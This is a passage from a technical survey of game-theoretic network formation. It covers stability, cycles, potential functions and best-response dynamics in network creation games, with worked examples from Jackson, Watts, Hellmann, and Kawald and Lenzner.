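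$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-m) + \frac{(n-m)(n-m-1)}{2}} = \frac{2}{n+m-1}.$$

When only two players have a link, either of them could become the centre, so the chance is twice as high, $4/(n+1)$. Multiplying the chances for every stage gives

$$P(\text{star}) = \frac{2^{\,n-1}\,n!}{(2n-2)!}.$$

| Players | Chance of a star |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 5 | 4.8% |
| 6 | 0.6% |
| 10 | about 1 in 3.4 million |

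Within this range of costs, the chance does not depend on $\delta$ or $c$. Song and van der Schaar (2015), in *Dynamic Network Formation with Foresighted Agents*, also conclude from earlier work on myopic players that reaching the efficient network depends on which pairs happen to meet early and becomes less likely as the group grows.

Missing the star may reduce the total payoff only slightly. In the example with four players, the circle's total payoff is less than 4 per cent below the star's. The loss is larger when links cost more. At $c = 0.4$, the two ends of a line of four no longer want to link, so the alternative to the star is the line. Its total payoff is 1.85, about 12 per cent below the star's 2.1. Watts's theorem concerns the chance of reaching the best network, which can be very small even if players usually get close to that network's total payoff.

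Some of the difficulty comes from players accepting the first partner who offers any gain. When three players are on a line, with $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.3$, a newcomer would earn 0.7 by linking to the middle player and 0.575 by linking to an end player, but accepts whichever comes first. Suppose instead that each period one randomly chosen player picks the best partner among those who would agree. The first two links then always produce a line of three. If the middle player or the newcomer moves next, a star forms, and if either end player moves next, a line of four forms. The chance of a star rises from 27 per cent to 50 per cent. The end players still prevent a star half the time because they also gain from linking to the newcomer, and nobody pays them to leave the newcomer to the middle player.

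### Paying the centre

Jackson (2005), in *The Economics of Social Networks*, points out that the stable networks could be very different if the other players could offer to pay the centre of a star to keep its links.

In the star of five players with $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.55$, the centre loses 0.05 on each link, so it would keep all four if each of the others paid it 0.1. It would then earn 0.2 instead of $-0.2$, the others would earn 0.6 each instead of 0.7, and nobody would want to change anything. Any payment between 0.05 and 0.7 per player would work.

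But a payment only moves money from one player to another, so it cannot make a link worthwhile for two players who jointly lose from it. The first pair to meet would lose 0.1 in total by linking, however they split the loss. Payments therefore make the star stable at this cost, but myopic players who start with no links would never reach it, because they would never form a first link even if they could pay each other.

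For some payoffs, no payments can make an efficient network stable, at least if players in identical positions get the same payment. In a three-player example that Jackson takes from his work with Wolinsky, if only two players are linked, they earn 6 each and the third earns nothing. If there are two links, the middle player earns 4.5 and the other two earn 4.25 each, for a total of 13, the highest possible. If all three are linked to each other, each earns 4.

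The middle player would earn 6 after cutting a link, so it needs a payment of at least 1.5 to keep both links. The other two can give up at most 0.25 each before they would rather link to each other. Together they can offer 0.5, which is 1.0 less than the middle player needs. Myopic players who started with no links would form one link and stop, with a total payoff of 12.

### Contracts between nodes in a communication network

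Arcaute, Johari and Mannor (2009), in *Network Formation*, included payments in the process of forming links. Their players are the nodes of a communication network, such as computers or companies that carry data, and every node has traffic to send to every other. One node requests a link from another, and the two agree on a contract that includes a payment from one to the other. Either can later break the contract, which removes the link. Traffic takes the shortest available route.

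If $d_i$ is the number of links node $i$ has, its payoff is

$$U_i = (\text{payments received} - \text{payments made}) - \pi d_i - r_i f_i - D_i .$$

Each link costs $\pi$ to maintain. Node $i$ carries $f_i$ units of traffic for others, at a cost of $r_i$ per unit, and incurs a penalty of $D_i$ for every destination it cannot reach. A network is stable if no node gains by breaking contracts and no pair gains by making a new one.

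In the connections model, a longer path reduces the value of a connection to the players at its ends, whereas in the contracting model a sender loses nothing when its traffic takes a longer route, and the nodes in between bear the cost.

Two nodes that are already connected through other nodes never both want a direct link. The link would add $\pi$ to each node's costs without reducing the traffic either carries for others, and any payment that helped one would hurt the other by the same amount. In a closed loop, at least one node gains by dropping a link, since everyone stays connected without it. If being disconnected is costly enough, the stable networks are therefore exactly the trees, which connect all the nodes without loops.

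There are $n^{n-2}$ possible trees on $n$ nodes, or 100 million for ten nodes. They all have $n - 1$ links and therefore the same maintenance cost, but some require much more forwarding than others. If every node sends one unit to every other, the nodes in a line forward a total of $n(n-1)(n-2)/3$ units, while the centre of a star forwards $(n-1)(n-2)$. With 30 nodes, the line's total is ten times the star's. The tree with the lowest total cost is a star centred on the node with the lowest routing cost.

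In Arcaute, Johari and Mannor's dynamics, nodes repeatedly revise their contracts and consider only their payoff in the current period. *Network Formation* (2009) gives simple assumptions under which the process converges to a stable network, and identifies a special case in which it converges to a star centred on a node with the lowest routing cost. In that case, myopic choices lead to the best stable network, whereas in Watts's model the star becomes less likely as the group grows.

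Payments can steer nodes towards that centre if they reflect the cost of carrying traffic. Every node looking for a link then gets the best terms from the node that can carry its traffic most cheaply. In Watts's model, a newcomer has no such reason to wait for the centre, and an outer player has no reason to turn the newcomer away.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Watts's players, because nodes in the contracting model are penalized for being disconnected. They therefore always want a first link and cannot get stuck with an empty network. The best stable network also may not be the best network overall. If links cost very little compared with routing, linking every pair directly would lower the total cost, but no two nodes would agree to the extra links because the savings would go to the nodes that had been carrying their traffic.

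### Unequal traffic

Real nodes send a lot of traffic to some destinations and none to others. Àlvarez and Fernàndez (2012), in an article also called *Network Formation*, extended the contracting model to any pattern of traffic. They found that computing a best response is then NP-complete, so they gave the nodes a simpler task. In each round, one randomly chosen node can break one contract, update the payment in one contract, propose one new contract, or do nothing. It chooses the option with the highest immediate payoff and breaks ties at random.

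Àlvarez and Fernàndez proved that this process settles on a stable network from any starting point, under these assumptions:

- Links have a positive maintenance cost, and every node has a positive chance of being the one to move.
- The penalty for being cut off from a group depends only on whether a node has a connection to it, and not on which link provides that connection.
- A node always prefers to be connected to more of the nodes with which it exchanges traffic, whatever the other costs.
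- The payment for a link is the same whichever of the two nodes proposes it.
- The payment for a link, in either direction, is larger between nodes that exchange traffic than between nodes that do not.

In the proof, Àlvarez and Fernàndez track how far the network is from a stable one by counting the surplus links that form loops, the links between nodes that exchange no traffic, the links still missing between nodes that do, and the payments that are out of date. The number of surplus links never rises. The sum of the second and third counts never rises either, because breaking a useful link creates at most one gap and every new link fills one. When only one gap remains, at least one node's best move is to fill it by linking directly to a node it exchanges traffic with. These moves eventually bring the process to rest.

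In general, their bound on the expected number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of nodes $n$. It drops to the order of $n^4 \ln n$ when all nodes send equal traffic to each other, or when the pairs that exchange traffic form a tree.

In the second of these cases, the tree of traffic is efficient and is the only network that is stable regardless of the payments. When every pair exchanges some traffic, a star centred on the cheapest router is stable and costs at most twice as much as the best network, but the worst stable network can cost more by a factor proportional to $n$. Àlvarez and Fernàndez's convergence theorem covers both networks, so with unequal traffic it guarantees that the nodes will stop revising their contracts, but not that they will form a star.

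## Conditions under which myopic change stops or cycles

Àlvarez and Fernàndez tracked quantities specific to their model, such as out-of-date payments, to prove that its nodes eventually stop revising their contracts. With other payoffs, an improving path can cycle forever. Game theorists have found more general conditions that prevent such cycles, but many standard models do not meet them.

### A stable network or a closed cycle

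A closed cycle is a set of two or more networks in which improving paths lead from each network to every other and never lead out of the set. Jackson and Watts (2001), in *The Existence of Pairwise Stable Networks*, showed that for any payoffs there is a pairwise stable network or a closed cycle.

To prove that a pairwise stable network or a closed cycle always exists, let $R(g)$ be the set containing network $g$ and every network that improving paths from $g$ can reach. There are finitely many networks, so we can choose a $g$ for which $R(g)$ has as few members as possible. Take any network $h$ in $R(g)$. Every network that players can reach from $h$ can also be reached from $g$, so $R(h)$ lies inside $R(g)$. Since $R(h)$ cannot have fewer members than $R(g)$, the two sets are the same, and some improving path leads from $h$ back to $g$ if they differ. If $R(g)$ contains only $g$, then $g$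 is pairwise stable. Otherwise, $R(g)$ is a closed cycle.

The argument also works when restricted to the networks that the players can reach from a given starting point, so from every network some improving path leads to a stable network or into a closed cycle. If pairs meet at random and each pair always has some chance of meeting, the players end up in one or the other with probability one, for the same reason that Bala and Goyal's players end up in a wheel.

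### Four traders who never settle

In an example that Jackson takes from his work with Watts, no network is stable. Each of four traders receives one unit of one of two goods, with equal probability, and wants some of both. Traders can exchange goods with anyone they are connected to, directly or through others. In units of 1/96, a trader's expected gain from trade is 12 when connected to one other trader, 16 when connected to two and 18 when connected to all three. Each link costs both traders it joins 5 units apiece.

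| Network | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {12, 34} | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 and 3 link |
| {12, 23, 34} | 13 | 8 | 8 | 13 | 3 cuts the link to 4 |
| {12, 23} | 11 | 6 | 11 | 0 | 2 cuts the link to 3 |
| {12} | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 and 4 link |

No other network is stable either. If some links form a loop, one of them brings no extra trade, so a player cuts it. If there is no loop, any connected group of three or more includes a player with only one link. That player's partner loses at most 4 in trade by cutting the link and saves 5. The only remaining networks consist of separate pairs and players with no links, but two unlinked players gain by linking, and so do members of two separate pairs. The closed cycle contains 33 of the 64 possible networks: all those whose links form two separate pairs, a line of four players, a line of three or a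 single pair.

### A closed cycle alongside a better stable network

Players can also cycle when a stable network exists. Tercieux and Vannetelbosch (2004), in *A Characterization of Stochastically Stable Networks*, give an example with five players in which the complete network pays everyone 8. It is stable, because without any one of its ten links everyone would earn 0. With three to nine links, each linked player earns 9 minus the number of links in the network. The payoffs with one or two links among players 1, 2 and 3 produce a cycle:

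| Network | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Next change | Gain to those who make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {12} | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 and 3 link | 1: 6 to 7; 3: 0 to 7 |
| {12, 13} | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 cuts the link to 2 | 1: 7 to 8 |
| {13} | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 and 3 link | 2: 0 to 7; 3: 6 to 7 |
| {13, 23} | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 cuts the link to 1 | 3: 7 to 8 |
| {23} | 0 | 6 | 8 | 1 and 2 link | 1: 0 to 7; 2: 6 to 7 |
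| {12, 23} | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 cuts the link to 3 | 2: 7 to 8 |

After the last change, the players are back at {12}.

The example needs one correction because, in the 2004 version, players 4 and 5 would each gain 6 by linking to each other whenever the others have two links. This link would lead out of the cycle to a stable network such as {12, 13, 45}. The cycle is closed if players 4 and 5 earn nothing in any network except the complete one.

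With that correction, each network in the cycle allows only the change listed in the table. Players 1, 2 and 3 average about 5.8 over the cycle and players 4 and 5 earn nothing, while all five would earn 8 in the complete network. But to reach the complete network, the players would have to add links that lower their own payoffs. Only ten of the other 1,023 networks have improving paths to it, and each of those ten is missing exactly one link.

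### Potential functions

A potential function assigns each network a number that rises with every change the players make. If such a function exists, players can never return to a network they have left, because every later network has a higher number. Every improving path must then stop at a pairwise stable network.

Call two networks adjacent if they differ by one link. Jackson and Watts considered a function $F$ such that, for any adjacent networks $g$ and $g'$,

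$$F(g') > F(g) \text{ if and only if an improving step leads from } g \text{ to } g'.$$

Jackson and Watts (2001) consider a function that assigns each network a number, such that an improving step leads from one network to an adjacent one (differing by a single link) exactly when the second has the higher number. If such a function exists, there are no cycles. Conversely, if there are no cycles and no indifference, such a function exists. No indifference means that between any two adjacent networks, an improving step leads one way or the other.

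To prove the converse, let $F(g)$ be minus the number of steps in the longest improving path from $g$. This is finite because there are no cycles. If an improving step leads from $g$ to $g'$, the longest improving path from $g$ is at least one step longer than the longest from $g'$, so $F(g') > F(g)$. Now suppose that $F(g') > F(g)$ for two adjacent networks. No improving step can lead from $g'$ to $g$, since every improving step raises $F$. Without indifference, an improving step must therefore lead from $g$ to $g'$.

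Jackson states the converse without the condition on indifference, but an example in *Network Potentials* (Chakrabarti and Gilles, 2005) shows why the condition matters. With three players, the only improving steps lead from {12, 13} to {12}, then to {12, 23}, and then to the complete network. There is no cycle, and $F$ would have to rise at each step, so it would be higher at the complete network than at {12, 13}. Adding the link 23 to {12, 13} would also produce the complete network, but players 2 and 3 are indifferent about adding it. That step is therefore not improving, so $F$ would have to be no higher at the complete network than at {12, 13}, which is a contradiction.

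The theorem describes exactly when cycles are absent, but it does not make them much easier to find. Constructing the function in the proof requires examining every improving path, which would already reveal any cycle. A potential function derived directly from the payoffs would be more useful.

### Links that benefit both players or neither

Chakrabarti and Gilles define two potentials of this kind. In an exact network potential $\omega$, both players gain the same amount from any link between them, and the potential rises by that amount:

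$$\omega(g) - \omega(g - ij) = u_i(g) - u_i(g - ij) = u_j(g) - u_j(g - ij).$$

An ordinal network potential requires only that the signs of these three differences agree. A link must therefore benefit both players, harm both, or leave both indifferent. Either kind of potential rules out cycles and guarantees a stable network.

Jackson shows that an exact potential always exists if players divide the total payoff according to the Myerson value. Suppose the players arrive in random order, and each brings their links to those already present. The Myerson value pays each player the average amount by which their arrival raises the total payoff.

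We can apply this to the earlier three-player example in which no payments could make the efficient network stable.

| Links | Total | Myerson payoffs | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 each | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 for each linked player, 0 for the other | 6 |
| 2 | 13 | 8⅓ for the middle player, 2⅓ for each of the others | 8⅓ |
| 3 | 12 | 4 each | 10 |

A potential guarantees that the players stop changing links, but the network they reach may be inefficient. Here, the first link raises the payoff of each of the two players who form it by 6, the second by 2⅓, and the third by 1⅔. The players therefore always reach the complete network and stay there, although two links would give a higher total payoff. The third link lowers the middle player's payoff by 4⅓, but that player cannot block it.

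Hellmann (2009), in *Convexity and Complementarity in Network Formation*, objects that in most models a link can benefit one player and harm the other. In the line of four at $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.3$, for example, player 1 wanted a link to player 3, who refused it. Hellmann adds that neither pair of researchers named a model from the literature that met their conditions. Chakrabarti and Gilles's 2005 version does name one, the connections model with $c < \delta - \delta^2$, where the total payoff is an ordinal potential. But at that cost every missing link is worth adding, so no potential is needed to show that the players will stop at the complete network.

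Hellmann regards Jackson and Watts's condition as similarly strong, but the condition covers some cases in which the two players disagree about a link. In the connections model with three players, $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.55$, the middle player on a line gains by cutting a link, while the player at the other end of that link drops from 0.2 to 0. This conflict rules out an ordinal network potential. Yet with these values every improving step is a cut, so minus the number of links is a function of the kind their condition requires.

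### When links make other links more valuable

Hellmann replaced potentials with two conditions on how much a player gains from a link:

- Convexity in own links: the gain does not fall when the player adds other links.
- Strategic complements: the gain does not fall when other players add links among themselves.

If both hold for every player, a stable network exists and there are no closed cycles. Suppose the players start from any network, cut links until nobody wants to cut another, and then add links whenever a pair agrees. Each new link leaves every existing link at least as valuable to its two ends as before, so nobody wants to cut anything. The players therefore reach a stable network after at most $n(n-1)$ changes. Cycles may still exist, but some sequence of these changes always leads from them to a stable network.

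The argument depends only on the sign of each gain, so Hellmann's published version, *On the existence and uniqueness of pairwise stable networks* (2013), assumes only ordinal versions of the two conditions.

A model by Goyal and Joshi meets both conditions. Players produce a good that benefits everyone, and each link lowers the production costs of both its ends. If players $i$ and $j$ have $d_i$ and $d_j$ links before they link to each other, player $i$ gains

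$$4.5 + d_i + 2d_j - c,$$

which rises with the number of links that either already has. With four players and $c = 5$, a first link would lose each end 0.5, so the empty network is stable. The complete network is also stable, because cutting a link would cost a player 5.5. Everyone earns 3.5 in the empty network and 41 in the complete one, but players who start with no links never form any.

Hellmann also gives a three-player example that violates both conditions and has no stable network. Every player earns 0 in the empty network and $-1$ in the complete network. If only players 1 and 2 are linked, they earn 2 each and player 3 earns 1. Players 1 and 3 then link, which raises their payoffs to 3 and 2 but lowers player 2's to 0. Player 2 cuts the link to player 1 and earns 1. Next, players 2 and 3 link, and player 1 cuts the link to player 3. Players 1 and 2 then link, and player 3 cuts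 the link to player 2, which returns play to the network where only players 1 and 2 are linked. The link between players 1 and 2 is worth 2 to player 2 when there are no other links, but $-1$ once players 1 and 3 are linked.

If additional links never make a link more valuable, myopic change may or may not cycle. But Hellmann proved that in this case, if players are never indifferent about adding or removing a link, no stable network can contain another. If one did, every network between them would also be stable, including two that differ by one link, which is impossible without indifference.

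The connections model is not of this kind, although Hellmann suggests that it is. With five players, $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.55$, both the empty network and the circle are stable, and the circle contains the empty network. A link to someone becomes more valuable to a player when that person gains new partners, and less valuable when the player already reaches those partners in another way. Neither set of conditions therefore determines what happens in this model.

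### Stable networks when payoffs are random

Another approach is to ask how many networks are stable for typical payoffs. *The Expected Number of Pairwise Stable Networks* (Herings, Predtetchinski and Seel, 2026) draws each player's payoff in each network independently from the same continuous distribution. Only the ranking of payoffs matters, so the distribution can be assumed to be uniform between 0 and 1.

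If players $i$ and $j$ earn $v_i$ and $v_j$ in the present network and are linked, the probability that neither wants to cut the link is $v_i v_j$. If they are not linked, the probability that at least one refuses a link is $1 - (1 - v_i)(1 - v_j)$, which is never smaller. When both earn 0.5, an existing link survives with probability 1/4 and a missing one stays missing with probability 3/4. Sparse networks are therefore more likely to be stable, because one player alone can cut or block a link. With three players, the probability of being stable is 46 per cent for the empty network, 18 per cent for each network with one link, 7 per cent for each with two and 4 per cent for the complete network.

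For any pair, the two probabilities above add up to $v_i + v_j$. This leads to a simple formula for the expected number of stable networks, which is the average of the product of $v_i + v_j$ over all pairs:

| Players | Possible networks | Expected number stable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1.25 | 16% |
| 4 | 64 | 2.2 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 26.3 | 0.08% |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | 193.6 | 0.009% |

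For larger groups, Herings and colleagues proved that the expected number is

$$2^{n(n-1)/2}\left(\frac{2}{n+1}\right)^n$$

multiplied by a factor between

$$e^{\frac{n(n-1)}{2(n+1)^2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{(n+1)(1-2^{-n})}{n}\right)^n.$$

As $n$ grows, these two bounds approach $\sqrt{e} \approx 1.65$ and $e \approx 2.72$. For ten players, they put the number of stable networks between about 2.0 million and 3.6 million, out of 35 trillion possible networks.

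Herings and colleagues bounded the variance in the number of stable networks, which ruled out the possibility that the high average came from a few sets of payoffs with a huge number of stable networks while most sets had none. If two networks differ by three or more links, the stability of one is independent of the stability of the other, because no payoff affects both. Almost all pairs of networks differ by at least that much. For ten players, the bound implies that the chance of having no stable network is at most about 0.1 per cent.

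Independent payoffs are a strong assumption because they mean that a player's payoff in one network doesn't help predict their payoff after a single link changes, even a link between two strangers. In the trading example, the gains from trade depend only on how many people a player can reach, and all four traders face the same cost per link. This regularity makes every network unstable, and randomly drawn payoffs would almost never have it.

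### Reaching a stable network

Some existence proofs do not use improving paths. Bich and Morhaim, in *On the Existence of Pairwise Stable Weighted Networks*, let each link have any strength between 0 and 1. Either player can weaken a link, but both must gain for it to strengthen. They proved that a stable network exists if payoffs change continuously and no player's payoff falls and then rises again as one of their links gets stronger. Fixary, Castera and Laraki (2026), in *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games*, extended the result to links among larger groups and to players with a limited budget of time or effort.

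Hellmann's three-player example of a cycle has a stable network if a link's strength is the probability that it is present, independently of the others, and players care about their expected payoffs. In this network, every link has strength $\sqrt{6} - 2$, or about 0.45. For each link, one player wants it to be stronger, but the other is indifferent and does not agree. But Bich and Morhaim's theorem does not show that players who adjust their links step by step would ever reach this network.

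*Potentials in Social Environments* (Demuynck, Herings and Seel, 2023) distinguishes strong from weak potentials. A strong potential rises with every improving step, so every improving path ends at a stable network. A weak potential rises with at least one improving step from each unstable network, so at least one improving path from that network ends at a stable one, but others may cycle.

Whether players find such a path can depend on the order in which they meet. Tercieux and Vannetelbosch give a three-player version of their cycle that players can leave. A player with no links gets 0. When there is only one link, one of the linked players gets 1 and the other gets 4. Everyone gets 2 when there are two links and 3 in the complete network. The players can cycle through the same six networks as before, but whenever there are two links, the two players not linked to each other would also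 gain by forming a link. Doing so completes the network, and nobody then wants to cut a link.

If pairs meet at random, the next change from a two-link network completes the network half the time, so the players soon leave the cycle. But the cycle can continue forever if players 1 and 2 start out linked and the pairs meet in a fixed, repeating order: 1 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 2 and 3. In the first round, players 1 and 3 link, 1 drops 2, and 2 and 3 link. In the next round, 3 drops 1, players 1 and 2 link, and 2 drops 3, which restores the original network. Every pair meets every third period, yet the players never reach the complete network. They average about 1.8 each, although they could all earn 3.

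Demuynck and colleagues also consider potentials that rise only when players choose their best available change. These are easier to find, but they don't rule out cycles when players accept any improvement. Even players who always choose their best change can cycle in some games with penalties for both links and distance.

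## Network creation games and the difficulty of computing a best response

Network creation games, as computer scientists call them, penalize players for both links and distance. Alex Fabrikant and colleagues introduced the first one in 2003 to model how the internet grew from the separate decisions of many service providers. Best responses are much harder to find in these games than in Bala and Goyal's, and players who do find them can still cycle through the same networks.

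### Paying for links and for distance

Each player pays $\alpha$ for every link they form, and everyone can use the link in both directions. Player $u$ tries to minimize

$$c_u = \alpha\,\ell_u + \sum_{v \neq u} d(u,v),$$

where $\ell_u$ is the number of links $u$ pays for and $d(u,v)$ is the distance from $u$ to $v$, which is infinite if no path connects them. In a common variant, a player pays for the largest of these distances instead of their sum.

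Linking two players who are at distance two or more saves each of them at least 1. If $\alpha$ is less than 2, every missing link is therefore worth adding for the group, and the complete network is efficient. If $\alpha$ is greater than 2, the star is efficient.

Kawald and Lenzner (2012) note in *On Dynamics in Selfish Network Creation* that for a wide range of $\alpha$, even the worst Nash network costs only a constant multiple of the efficient one. Myopic players would therefore do fairly well if they could find any Nash network.

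### Why a best response is hard to find

In Bala and Goyal's model without decay, a player needs only one link to each player or loop at the top of the network. That rule fails when distance matters, because the choice of whom to link to affects the player's distance to everyone else.

Suppose a newcomer joins $m$ players who already have a network, and $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2. If anyone were at distance three or more from the newcomer, a direct link to them would save at least 2 and cost less than that. A best response therefore leaves everyone within distance two. If it uses $k$ links, $k$ players are at distance one and the other $m - k$ at distance two, so the newcomer pays

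$$\alpha k + k + 2(m-k) = 2m + (\alpha - 1)k.$$

The newcomer's best response is to link to as few players as possible while making sure that everyone else is a neighbour of at least one of them. Such a group of players is called a dominating set, and finding the smallest one in a network is NP-hard. A fast method for computing best responses could be used to find smallest dominating sets, so computing a best response is NP-hard too.

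For example, if six players are on a line 1–2–3–4–5–6 and $\alpha = 1.5$, the newcomer's best response is to link to players 2 and 5, for a total cost of 13. The best response is easy to see on a line, but not in an irregular network of a thousand players.

The same difficulty arises in several related games:

- Bilò, Gualà and colleagues (2014), in *The Max-Distance Network Creation Game on General Host Graphs*, proved it for the largest distance when players can form only certain links.
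- Chauhan, Lenzner and colleagues (2016), in *On Selfish Creation of Robust Networks*, proved it for players who expect one random link to fail. Their newcomer needs a set of partners that gives everyone else at least two neighbours in it, in case one of the links disappears.

Lenzner points out in *On Dynamics in Basic Network Creation Games* that this hardness also means players cannot efficiently tell whether they have reached a Nash network, because they would have to know that no player has a better set of links.

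### Changing one link at a time

Researchers have therefore also studied players who consider only simple changes. In a version by Alon and colleagues, links are free but their number is fixed, and a player can only swap one of their links for a link to someone else. The player at either end of a link can swap it. Lenzner later returned to links that cost $\alpha$ and let players make greedy moves, which buy, delete or swap one link at a time.

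With 31 players, someone who pays for three links has at most 3 deletions, 27 purchases and 81 swaps to consider. That is 111 options, compared with more than a billion possible sets of links.

The drawback is that a player who makes only greedy moves can get stuck. Suppose the newcomer to the line of six has links to players 1, 3 and 5, for a total cost of 13.5. Another link would cost 1.5 and reduce the total distance by only 1. Deleting any of the three would save 1.5 but add at least 2 in distance. A swap cannot help either, because three players are already at distance one and the other three at distance two, the minimum possible with three links. To reduce the cost to 13, the newcomer would have to replace the links to 1 and 3 with a single link to 2, which takes more than one greedy move.

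The problem can become hard again when a player considers a few more changes at once. Lenzner proved that finding the best combination of several swaps is NP-hard in general, but very fast when the network is a tree, with no loops.

### Swaps on a tree

On trees, players who swap edges are also guaranteed to reach a stable network. Lenzner proved this for summed distances by using the total of all players' distances as a potential function.

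Suppose player $v$ in a tree swaps a link to $u$ for a link to $w$, and this reduces $v$'s total distance to the other players by $\Delta$. Removing the old link splits the tree into two parts. Everyone on $v$'s side reaches the other side through $v$, so each of their total distances also falls by $\Delta$. Distances are the same in both directions, so the combined reduction for players on the other side equals that for players on $v$'s side. If $v$'s side has $a$ players including $v$, the sum of all players' total distances therefore falls by $2a\Delta$, which is at least 2.

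The total cannot fall forever, and the star is the only tree in which nobody wants to swap. Any other tree contains four players in a row, 1–2–3–4. Cutting the three links between them would split the tree into four groups, with sizes $s_1$ to $s_4$. If player 1 swaps the link to 2 for one to 3, player 1 gets one step closer to the third and fourth groups and one step farther from the second, for a gain of $s_3 + s_4 - s_2$. If player 4 swaps the link to 3 for one to 2, the gain is $s_1 + s_2 - s_3$. The two gains add up to $s_1 + s_4$, which is positive, so at least one of the two players wants to swap.

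The tree with the highest total is the line, at $(n^3 - n)/3$, and the star's total is $2(n-1)^2$. Since each swap removes at least 2, the players reach a star after at most

$$\frac{(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{6}$$

swaps, whatever order they move in and even if they don't choose their best swaps. For ten players, this is 84.

They get there much faster if the player with the highest cost always moves next and makes their best swap. Lenzner showed that this takes at most $n - 3$ swaps when $n$ is even, or 7 for ten players. The highest-cost player in a tree always has only one link, and their best swap is to the player with the lowest total distance to the remaining players. When $n$ is even, there is exactly one such player, and everyone who moves later links to the same one. When $n$ is odd, two players may tie at first, and movers may link to either before settling on one. The process then takes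 up to $n + \lceil n/2 \rceil - 5$ swaps.

Kawald and Lenzner extended these results to players who care about their largest distance. The total cost no longer works as a potential, so they sorted all players' costs from highest to lowest and showed that each swap lowers the first entry that changes. The process again ends within the order of $n^3$ swaps, at either a star or two linked centres with every other player attached to one of them. If the worst-off player always moves next and makes their best swap, the process takes on the order of $n \log n$ swaps.

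### A cycle of best responses

A single extra link can break this guarantee. Kawald and Lenzner found that the dynamics can cycle in networks with $n$ players and $n$ links, one more than a tree has, even though each player pays for exactly one link and can swap only that one.

Kawald and Lenzner also found cycles in the original game, where players can buy, delete and swap any number of links. Every move in their cycles is a best response, whereas the cycles others had found earlier included some moves that improved a player's position but were not the best available.

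Their example for summed distances has seven players and works for any $\alpha$ between 7 and 8. The players start on a line, 1–2–3–4–5–6–7. Player 7 pays for the link to 6, player 3 for the link to 2, player 4 for the link to 3 and player 5 for the link to 6. Only players 3, 6 and 7 move. The table gives their costs before each move when $\alpha = 7.5$.

| Move | Player 3 | Player 6 | Player 7 | What happens next |
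|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 | 16 | 28.5 | 7 swaps the link to 6 for one to 3 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 19 | 22.5 | 6 buys a link to 2 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 18.5 | 21.5 | 3 deletes the link to 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 20.5 | 28.5 | 7 swaps the link to 3 for one to 6 |
| 5 | 19 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 3 buys a link to 2 |
| 6 | 18.5 | 16.5 | 21.5 | 6 deletes the link to 2 |

After the sixth move, the players are back on the original line.

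Player 7 starts at the end of the line and saves 6 by moving closer to the middle. This leaves player 6 at an end, so 6 buys a shortcut to player 2 and saves 0.5. The shortcut gives player 3 another route to player 2, so 3 deletes its own link and also saves 0.5. But this deletion raises player 7's cost by 7 and player 6's by 2. The players are now on a line again, 7–3–4–5–6–2–1, with player 7 back at the end and players 3 and 6 in each other's places. The last three moves repeat the first three with players 3 and 6 swapped.

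Each move lowers the mover's own cost, but the group's total cost shows no lasting decline. The total is 157 when the players are on a line, falls to 132.5 after each purchase, and rises again at the next deletion, whereas a star would have a total cost of 117.

The cycle for the largest distance, with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, is simpler. Two players take turns buying a link to the same third player and then deleting it. Each link reduces its owner's largest distance by at least 2 when the owner buys it. Once the other player has changed their links too, the reduction is only 1, which is less than the link's price $\alpha$.

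These cycles require $\alpha$ to lie in a narrow range, but others do not. In the game with restricted links, Bilò and colleagues constructed a cycle of improving responses for every positive $\alpha$ below $n/2 - 6$.

### Cycles with and without a way out

A cycle shows that some sequence of moves never ends, but another sequence from the same network may end quickly. Suppose that player 1 pays for the link to player 2 on the original line of seven. Player 7 saves as much by linking to player 4 as to player 3. If 7 chooses 4, player 1's best response is to replace the link to 2 with one to 4. Player 4 now has links with 1, 3, 5 and 7, while 2 is linked to 3 and 6 is linked to 5. Nobody can gain from any change at $\alpha = 7.5$, so two best responses have led to a Nash network. If the players moved in random order and broke ties at random, they would eventually leave the cycle.

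In the original game, Kawald and Lenzner could not find a cycle in which only one player at a time wants to move. They left open the possibility that a suitable order of moves always leads to a stable network.

Suppose instead the seven players can form only the links that appear in the cycle. Players 1 and 7 can then no longer link to 4, and in every network of the cycle only one player can gain, and in only one way. No sequence of improving responses from the line therefore reaches a stable network, whatever order the players move in.

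Chauhan and colleagues found such a trap without forbidding any links. In their game, one link fails at random after the network has formed, and each player tries to minimize $\alpha$ times the number of links they create plus the sum of distances they expect after the failure. Two players can protect themselves by having two links between them. With ten players and $\alpha = 10.3$, there is a cycle of six networks in which exactly one player can gain at each step, and only by one particular change. They checked every possible change of links by computer.

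Inertia and random tie-breaking, which led Bala and Goyal's players to a wheel, make no difference here because there are no ties and nobody else wants to move. Accepting smaller improvements doesn't help either. A stable network does exist at this cost, a star with two links between the centre and every other player, but the ten players cannot reach it through a sequence of changes that each benefit the player making them.

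In one case, a player may do better by choosing a smaller improvement than the best response. When players can swap only links they own and want to minimize their summed distance to others, Kawald and Lenzner found a network from which no sequence of best responses converges. At one step of the cycle, however, the player moving can also make a swap that reduces their summed distance by less, and this swap leads out of the cycle. Kawald and Lenzner had to forbid one link to rule out this swap.

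Improving responses can fail to converge even when a new link needs both players' consent. In another of their examples, there are eleven players, and the two players joined by a link split its cost equally. For $\alpha$ between 10 and 12, there is a starting network from which no sequence of improving responses converges. This is worse than anything they found in the original game, where one player pays the whole cost of a link.

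### How common cycles are

More recent games also have cycles. In *Network Creation Games with 2-Neighborhood Maximization*, a player pays $\alpha$ for each link and 1 for every player more than two links away. Three players can make six improving swaps and end up back at the starting network. This cycle exists at every $\alpha$ because swaps do not change how many links anyone pays for. However, the swaps need not be best responses.

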